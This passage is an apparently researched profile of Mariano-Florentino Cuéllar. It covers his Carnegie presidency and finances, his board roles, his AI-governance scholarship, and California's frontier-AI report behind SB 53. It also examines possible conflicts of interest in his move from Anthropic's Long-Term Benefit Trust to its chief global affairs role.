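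### New programs and more work on AI

Carnegie California, the Palo Alto office, started in 2022 with a $2 million gift from a Californian foundation. It was based on the idea that a state with California's economy has something like its own foreign policy. Its scholars first studied AI governance, the state's climate ties with Asia and the role of diaspora communities in the state's politics. They later did research for a state platform where residents could deliberate about policy.

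Two research programs also began in 2022. The Global Order and Institutions Program, under Stewart Patrick, studies how countries can cooperate when bodies like the United Nations and the G7 are too slow or divided. The Sustainability, Climate, and Geopolitics Program was started with a gift of at least $10 million from a trustee. Its products include the Disaster Dollar Database, which tracks federal spending on disaster recovery. In a paper for the program's clean energy task force, Milo McBride argued that Chinese companies dominated production of clean energy technologies and that the United States should respond by investing in innovation.

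Carnegie's AI work grew out of an existing technology program and an Asia program that already studied China. In 2022 a large foundation grant paid for research on China's AI industry and technology policy. By 2024 Carnegie was running back-channel talks between American and Chinese AI experts, with support from Schmidt Futures, and had received $1 million for AI work from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Carnegie's accounts don't list AI spending separately, so there is no good measure of how much the work grew.

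### Who pays for the research

Critics of think tanks have long complained that scholars go easy on their funders, and some of Carnegie's donors have a stake in the subjects it studies. In the year to June 2024, Taiwan's representative office in Washington gave money for research on Asia, ExxonMobil for work on China and Russia, and the US military's European Command for work on Russia. Google gave between $550,000 and $1 million, partly for the technology program, which studies AI. OpenAI gave that program between $100,000 and $250,000. Anthropic, Cuéllar's later employer, is not on the donor lists for 2022 or 2024.

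In Carnegie's defense, it publishes who gave, roughly how much and for which program, so readers can check a paper against the list. Its donors' interests also conflict with one another, and OpenAI's gift was at most half a percent of Carnegie's spending that year. But a gift that small can still matter a good deal to a single program, and scholars know who funds their program.

The Hewlett Foundation, where Cuéllar had been on the board since 2014, gave Carnegie between $1 million and $2 million in each of the two years. Hewlett had funded Carnegie before he became Carnegie's president, so the grants are not evidence of favoritism. But his two roles created a conflict of interest, and a director in that position should stay out of decisions about the grants.

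### Did Carnegie become more financially independent?

Stanford Law School's biography also says that Carnegie "strengthened its financial independence" under Cuéllar. Carnegie's net assets, reported in tax filings compiled by ProPublica, provide a rough test of that claim. Net assets are what an organization owns minus what it owes. Carnegie's are mostly its endowment, along with its building and gifts that donors have promised but not yet paid.

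| Year to June | Revenue ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) | Net assets ($ million) | Net assets as years of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 57.2 | 38.5 | 345.9 | 9.0 |
| 2021 | 73.2 | 38.5 | 481.7 | 12.5 |
| 2022 | 75.9 | 39.8 | 474.3 | 11.9 |
| 2023 | 59.9 | 47.2 | 479.0 | 10.1 |
| 2024 | 86.8 | 52.6 | 526.4 | 10.0 |

Carnegie's net assets jumped in the 2021 financial year, before Cuéllar arrived four months into the next one. Between June 2021 and June 2024, net assets grew by 9 percent while consumer prices rose by about 16 percent, so the assets shrank in real terms. Annual spending rose by 37 percent over the same period.

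Carnegie became less financially independent between 2022 and 2024, if independence means covering its expenses with its own money. Money drawn from investments covered about 40 percent of operating expenses in 2022 and about 35 percent in 2024. Most of the rest had to come from donors, who restricted 84 percent of their contributions to a particular purpose or period in 2022 and 94 percent in 2024.

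Some evidence supports the opposite view. Net assets free of donor restrictions more than doubled, from $19.6 million in June 2021 to $41.5 million in June 2024. About $9 million of that increase came from a contract tied to interest rates, which gained value as rates rose, but the remaining $13 million or so is still substantial. Carnegie also took in more than it spent in every year in the table.

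In the year to June 2025, Carnegie reported revenue of $49.7 million and expenses of $53.7 million. One weak year is not alarming, because nonprofits often have to count a multi-year gift as income in the year the donor promises it, which raises income that year and lowers it in the following ones. Carnegie's annual reports also count income differently from its tax filings, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

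When he left, Cuéllar said Carnegie was "financially healthy", and the accounts support this better than they support the claim about independence. He raised a lot of money and used it to expand the institution, and his successor has to keep raising money.

The president's pay also rose. Carnegie reported paying Cuéllar $824,418 in its 2024 filing, plus about $53,000 in other compensation. In its 2021 filing, it reported paying Burns $537,185, plus about $44,000.

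### The nuclear task force

Cuéllar co-chaired the bipartisan Task Force on Nuclear Proliferation and U.S. National Security, which reported in September 2025. Its members considered how the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries would affect American security, and how the United States could use its power to prevent that spread. They called for a revitalized strategy against proliferation and new mechanisms to protect American interests.

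The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described this as the first high-level effort of its kind since 1964, when President Lyndon Johnson, after China's first nuclear test, asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric whether the United States should try to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. The committee said it should, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was ready for signature less than four years later. Carnegie's claim is a little overstated, because commissions that Congress created reported on weapons of mass destruction in 1999 and 2008, though one concentrated on how the government was organized and the other largely on terrorism.

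The old question had come up again because some of the countries debating nuclear weapons were American allies. Most South Koreans, for example, say in polls that they want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. Supporters argue that an ally with its own weapons would not have to trust an American president to risk a nuclear war on its behalf. Opponents usually object that each new arsenal adds chances for accident or theft, tempts enemies to strike before it is ready, and gives neighboring countries a reason to build one too.

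This task force could persuade officials and members of Congress, but nobody in government had to respond, and no president was waiting for its answer as one had been for that of Gilpatric's committee.

### Two advisory boards in Washington

During the Biden administration, Cuéllar also sat on two federal boards of outside advisers. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose forerunner Eisenhower created in 1956, tells the president how well the intelligence agencies collect and analyze information and whether they are properly organized. Its members can see secret material, and most of what they write stays secret. The Foreign Affairs Policy Board, created in 2011, gives the secretary of state independent advice on longer-term foreign policy.

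Both boards only give advice. Carnegie's biography of him mentions both without giving dates. A Hewlett Foundation biography, apparently written earlier in his time at Carnegie, lists only the State Department board, so he probably joined the intelligence board later. The secrecy makes it practically impossible to judge what he contributed there. It also meant that he was privately advising the government his scholars wrote about while leading an institution known for independent analysis. This is common in Washington, and it gives a think tank's president a better sense of what officials need, but he can't share much of what he learns.

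### The Harvard Corporation

In 2019 Cuéllar joined the Harvard Corporation, the smaller and more powerful of Harvard's two governing boards. Its 13 members, including the university's president, oversee Harvard's finances and choose new presidents with the consent of the larger Board of Overseers.

In December 2022 the Harvard Corporation elected Claudine Gay, a political scientist and dean, as the university's president. Its fellows, including Cuéllar, had made up most of the search committee. A year later, at a congressional hearing on antisemitism, Gay said that whether calls for the genocide of Jews broke Harvard's rules depended on the context. The answer caused an uproar, and critics also accused her of plagiarism in her academic work.

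On December 12, 2023, the fellows unanimously declared their support for Gay. They disclosed that they had known of the plagiarism allegations since October and had arranged a review, which found a few cases of inadequate citation but no research misconduct. Further allegations followed, and she resigned on January 2, 2024. Many professors and donors blamed the Corporation for examining her work too lightly before choosing her and for handling the allegations too secretively. Its defenders thought that outsiders, including politicians, had driven her out for reasons that had little to do with her citations.

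Cuéllar shares responsibility for choosing Gay and for the statement supporting her. The fellows deliberate in private, so his own part in her departure is not documented.

The same is true of Harvard's dispute with the Trump administration. In April 2025 the administration demanded changes to Harvard's governance, hiring and admissions, along with outside audits of the range of opinion on campus. Alan Garber, Gay's successor, refused, a risk he could hardly have taken without the Corporation's support. Within hours the government froze about $2.2 billion in research grants, and Harvard sued. In September a federal judge in Boston ruled that the freeze was illegal, and the administration appealed.

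### Other boards and honors

The Hewlett Foundation, one of the largest private foundations in the United States, named Cuéllar its next board chair while Larry Kramer was president. Kramer had been dean of Stanford Law School when Cuéllar taught there. The foundation is based in Menlo Park, California, and makes grants for education, the environment, the arts and other causes. Its board sets the budget, approves the broad strategy and hires the president. After Kramer left, the board under Cuéllar chose Amber Miller, a physicist and university dean, as president.

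Cuéllar also sits on the council of the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The institute is best known for its Restatements, in which it tries to set out clearly what American courts have decided on subjects like contracts and injuries. They aren't law, but judges often rely on them. The council reviews each draft before the wider membership votes on it, so a council member can influence the wording of a rule that courts may then adopt.

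He chaired the board of CASBS, a residential center for social scientists at Stanford, from 2016 to 2021. He also chaired the board of a Stanford institute that works on business innovation in developing economies. He later served on the boards of the AI organizations Inflection AI and LawZero.

His main honors and invited lectures, mostly as Stanford Law School lists them, are:

- Member of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences
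- Barbara Harrell-Bond lecturer, Oxford University, 2012
- Honorary doctor of laws, Santa Clara University, 2016
- Commencement speaker, Stanford University, 2017
- Lloyd Cutler Distinguished Visitor, American Academy in Berlin, 2017
- Castle Lecturer in ethics, politics and economics, Yale University, 2019

### The succession

On January 15, 2026, Carnegie announced that Cuéllar would step down in July, after nearly five years, and return to Stanford. Jane Hartley, a former ambassador who became board chair in 2025, led the search for a successor.

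On June 11 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced that it had chosen Avril Haines as its next president. She had been director of national intelligence under Biden and deputy director of the CIA under Obama, so the trustees had returned to someone with long experience in national security. Neither announcement named an interim president for the weeks between Cuéllar's departure and her first day, September 28.

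## How did he come to work on AI, and then for Anthropic?

Cuéllar's work on AI began with an old problem in administrative law: how to check the staff who make most of an agency's decisions on its leaders' behalf. In his 2016 paper *Cyberdelegation and the Administrative State*, he asked how well the existing checks would work if agencies left decisions to software instead.

An official who rejects a claim for disability benefits, for example, has to explain why, and a judge can send the case back if the explanation is poor. If a program trained on past claims recommends the rejection, the official may sign it without knowing how the program reached its answer. The more reliable the program seems, the less carefully people are likely to check it. Cuéllar didn't conclude that agencies should avoid such programs, since human officials can be biased and inconsistent too. But a program usually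 needs a precise goal, and laws often give agencies vague ones that the public keeps arguing about.

He was already a judge by then, and he later argued in *A Common Law for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that courts would help govern AI by deciding ordinary disputes one at a time, even if legislatures passed no laws about it. When a self-driving car injures a pedestrian, for example, a court has to decide whether the manufacturer was careful enough. Judges can adjust their answers as the technology changes. But they mostly deal with harms that have already happened and led to a lawsuit, so this approach is poorly suited to the rare disasters that later worried California's legislators.

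Cuéllar kept teaching at Stanford while on the court. According to Anthropic, he began organizing classes on AI there nearly a decade ago. He also gave talks on AI as a justice, including one at the Ninth Circuit's judicial conference that At the Lectern covered.

His most detailed work on the subject is *Government by Algorithm* (2020), which he wrote with the law professors David Freeman Engstrom, Daniel Ho and Catherine Sharkey for the Administrative Conference, where he had once been a council member. With a team of law and computer science students, they looked for uses of AI at 142 federal departments and agencies, leaving out the military and intelligence services. They found 157 uses across 64 of the agencies (45 percent). Agency staff had built just over half of the tools. The computer scientists on the team rated only 12 percent of the uses as highly sophisticated.

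The count included plans and pilots as well as working systems, so it doesn't show that nearly half of the agencies relied on AI. In the case studies, the Securities and Exchange Commission used AI tools to look for insider trading, and the Social Security Administration used them to catch mistakes in draft disability decisions. The paper also suggested that an agency adopting such a tool have people decide a random sample of cases without it, then compare the results to see whether the tool was misleading its staff.

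Cuéllar also tested how regulation might affect companies. With the economists Yong Suk Lee and Michael Webb and the researcher Benjamin Larsen, he ran an online experiment on more than a thousand American managers. Those who read about possible AI regulation attached more importance to safety, privacy, bias and transparency, but were less willing to adopt AI. The managers were only stating their intentions and may act differently when a law takes effect, but the result suggested that rules could slow the adoption of AI even when they work as intended.

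At Carnegie, which was expanding its study of AI, he turned to international competition. He and the China scholar Matt Sheehan argued in *Foreign Policy* in 2023 that the United States would gain little by beating China if it couldn't control the technology it had built. In 2024 he published *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* with eight coauthors, most of them computer scientists, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. They rejected both a hands-off approach and what they called overregulation, and proposed 18 goals for research that would benefit the public.

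### The California working group

By then Cuéllar was also advising Governor Newsom. In 2024 California's legislature had passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a model helped to cause a catastrophe, such as a mass-casualty attack.

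Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security by focusing on the largest models, because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules didn't depend on whether a model was used in risky settings. The same day, he announced that three experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails": Cuéllar; Jennifer Chayes, a mathematician who heads Berkeley's college of computing; and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill.

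The three published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. They did not endorse any bill. They argued mainly that developers knew far more about their models than anyone else, so the state should start by making that information public. They compared AI with tobacco, whose makers had known about its dangers long before the public did. They also warned that early choices are hard to reverse, as engineers had discovered after building the internet without strong security.

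Wiener had introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in early 2025. In July he expanded it, citing the working group's advice, and on September 29, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed it. Most of the main recommendations have a counterpart in the law:

| What the working group advised | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Make developers disclose how they manage risks | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
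| Protect employees who reveal dangers | Developers may not punish them, and large ones must provide an anonymous channel |
| Collect reports of accidents and other harmful events | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Encourage independent testing, and protect outside testers from lawsuits | Large developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any, and testers get no protection |
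| Choose thresholds that fit the purpose, and keep them up to date | The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with stricter duties for companies earning over $500 million a year |

The working group's draft drew support from people who had disagreed about SB 1047. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had criticized that bill, called the draft a promising step, and Wiener welcomed it too. Industry groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, warning that it would discourage innovation. Others in the industry wanted Congress to set a single standard so that companies wouldn't have to follow a different law in each state.

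The opposite criticism is that the law is weak. A company has to publish a safety plan and follow it, but no regulator has to approve the plan. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company above the threshold. SB 53 also left out the earlier bill's audits and its provision for suing developers over catastrophes. Whether the law is enough depends partly on how much pressure the published information creates, and it only took effect in January 2026.

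The three leaders issued the report jointly, and more than a dozen other people helped write it, including two of Cuéllar's colleagues at Carnegie, so his own contribution is hard to isolate. The approach fits his earlier work, though. Agencies have long collected reports of plane accidents and drug side effects, and he had spent years studying how officials get the information they need. Stanford University and Reuters both say the report "informed" the law. That seems about right, since Wiener had been working on AI legislation before the group existed, and some of SB 53's whistleblower protections were already in his first version.

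### Seven months in 2026

In January 2026, Stanford named Cuéllar director of both CASBS, whose board he had once chaired, and Knight-Hennessy Scholars, which pays for up to three years of graduate study at Stanford. He would start both jobs that summer, when he would also return to the law school. John Hennessy, a former Stanford president who had led the scholars program since founding it in 2016, said he thought Cuéllar was the ideal person to take over.

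On January 21, Cuéllar also joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public good against profit. But they don't have to answer to the public, and in an ordinary company the stockholders elect and remove them. Anthropic set up the trust to try to change those incentives. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it choose some of the directors, and that number was to grow to a majority. Trustees serve one-year terms.

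In 2026, apparently while Cuéllar was a trustee, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, to Anthropic's board. Directors chosen by the trust then held a majority, with four of the seven seats, Anthropic announced. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, became the fourth trustee in July, Quartz (2026) reported, joining Cuéllar and two others.

He began both Stanford jobs in July. On August 4, Anthropic announced that he would become its first chief global affairs officer. He left both jobs on August 10 and took leave from the law school. Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026) quotes Abby Smith Rumsey, who chaired the CASBS board, as saying, "This change comes as a surprise to all of us." She noted how short his time as director had been but also called him a close friend of the center.

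Cuéllar was the fourth person to lead CASBS since August 2022, counting two interim directors, so the center had reason to want someone who would stay. It chose Lara Tiedens, a social psychologist and former college president who had been interim director for the year before he arrived. She became permanent director on September 1, according to Stanford University's *Lara Tiedens appointed as CASBS director*. Her year in charge probably limited the disruption. She had already started a fellowship for practitioners and a summer institute on using AI in social science.

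### The job, and the disputes he inherited

Cuéllar's main task in Washington is to find common ground with the Trump administration, which had two serious disputes with Anthropic when he arrived. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued. In August the case was before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, according to the Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuellar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026).

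The other dispute was about foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In June the administration ordered the company to restrict that access on national security grounds, and Anthropic responded by disabling the models. The government lifted the ban about three weeks later, after the company agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (2026). *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the company's troubles to its decision not to adapt to how Washington works under Trump.

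A company spokesperson told Reuters that Anthropic wanted a consensus builder with experience of government and AI, though a former Obama aide may seem an odd choice to repair those relations. Oren Cass, who founded the conservative think tank American Compass and had organized bipartisan lunches with Cuéllar, told Dastin that Cuéllar would be "open-minded" about the administration's positions. Cass is a friend of Cuéllar's, but he also has influence among the Republicans Cuéllar needs to persuade. Cantil-Sakauye, who had once complained that Cuéllar's dissent in the Yelp case misstated her views, told the Daily Journal that he was a "peace maker" who could lower the temperature in a room.

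The public record of his first four months in the job is mostly about what the company did. In October, Anthropic committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up scientific research with AI. Later that month it offered government customers a 40 percent discount through the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, according to Anthropic's *Partnerships* page. It also opened an office in Singapore and signed an agreement with the government there on AI safety and model evaluation. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* that the company didn't say how much it would invest or how many people it would employ.

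All of this falls within Cuéllar's responsibilities, but such deals can take months to negotiate, so he may have inherited some of them. The deals show that Anthropic could still do business with parts of the federal government despite its fight with the Pentagon.

Cuéllar made his clearest statement about the job when he took it, saying that democracies must "set the terms" on which AI advances and that no place was more consequential for that work than Anthropic. He had been advising a governor the year before, and his claim about Anthropic is debatable. A company can propose terms and lobby for them, but in a democracy, legislators and voters are supposed to set them.

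### Did he have a conflict of interest?

Cuéllar helped write the advice behind a law that Anthropic endorsed in September 2025. Less than four months after Newsom signed the law, Cuéllar joined the body that selects most of Anthropic's directors. He joined the company's management less than seven months later.

SB 53 suited Anthropic. The company has to obey the law like its competitors, but when it endorsed the bill, it said that it and other leading developers already followed many of the practices involved. The law would therefore require relatively little change from Anthropic and keep competitors from dropping those practices. There is no evidence that Cuéllar was discussing a job in the industry while he worked on the report, though a skeptic could suspect that he had gone easy on AI companies in the hope of one. He had preferred moderate, flexible rules for years before the report,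 and he and his colleagues recommended more outside scrutiny than legislators adopted.

His move from the trust is harder to defend. The trust's job is to choose directors who will hold management to the company's public mission, even when that costs money. Trustees are paid for their time but can't own a stake in the company, so they have no reason to favor profit. If a trustee can move straight into a senior job at the company, he has a reason to stay on good terms with the people he is supposed to help oversee. Cuéllar now reports to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and one of its directors, who welcomed him to the trust in January.

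The timing makes this worse because the existing trustees choose new ones, so Cuéllar was presumably involved in choosing Bernanke less than four weeks before Anthropic announced Cuéllar's own job. Companies often take longer than that to hire a senior executive. There is no public account of when the talks began or whether he stepped back from the trust's business during them. It is also unclear how Anthropic pays him. Technology companies usually give executives stock, and Anthropic had confidentially filed papers that gave it the option to go public.

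In his defense, he gave up the trust seat to take the job, so he isn't choosing directors while working for them. Anthropic said the trust would pick his successor through its normal process. Someone who has spent months thinking about the company's public mission may also be useful inside it, where people make the daily decisions. A waiting period between the two roles would still have answered much of the criticism, but Anthropic's published description of the trust doesn't mention one.

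How much this matters depends on how powerful the trust is. Outsiders have doubted that it could resist the company's investors, as in the LessWrong forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic itself says that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust's independence from management is also in some doubt. Quartz reported that trustees are selected independently of management and investors, but Anthropic (2026) said in January that the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic".

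Cuéllar is married to Lucy Koh, a judge on the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from Judge Lin's court. Federal law disqualifies a judge whose spouse is an officer of a company in the case, so Koh could not take part in an appeal of Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon.

### Which boards is he still on?

Some of his biographies are out of date. Stanford Law School's page lists him as on leave but still as a trustee of Anthropic, a position he gave up in August. It also lists him as chair of the Hewlett Foundation's board and a member of the Harvard Corporation. He held both seats in January and probably still does, since neither is an obvious obstacle to his new job. The Harvard seat could be awkward, however, because Harvard has been fighting the same administration in court. He may be helping to oversee one lawsuit against the administration while his employer pursues another.

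It is less clear whether he is still on the board of Inflection AI. Inflection became known for a chatbot called Pi and now sells AI to businesses, as Anthropic does on a far larger scale. American antitrust law generally forbids an officer of one company from being a director of a competitor, unless the overlap in sales is small. That would have given him a strong reason to leave, though the law school's page still lists him as a director.

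LawZero is a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer kinds of AI. Cuéllar's biography on LawZero's website lists him as president of Carnegie, so it predates his departure from there in July and doesn't show whether he stayed on LawZero's board after joining Anthropic.
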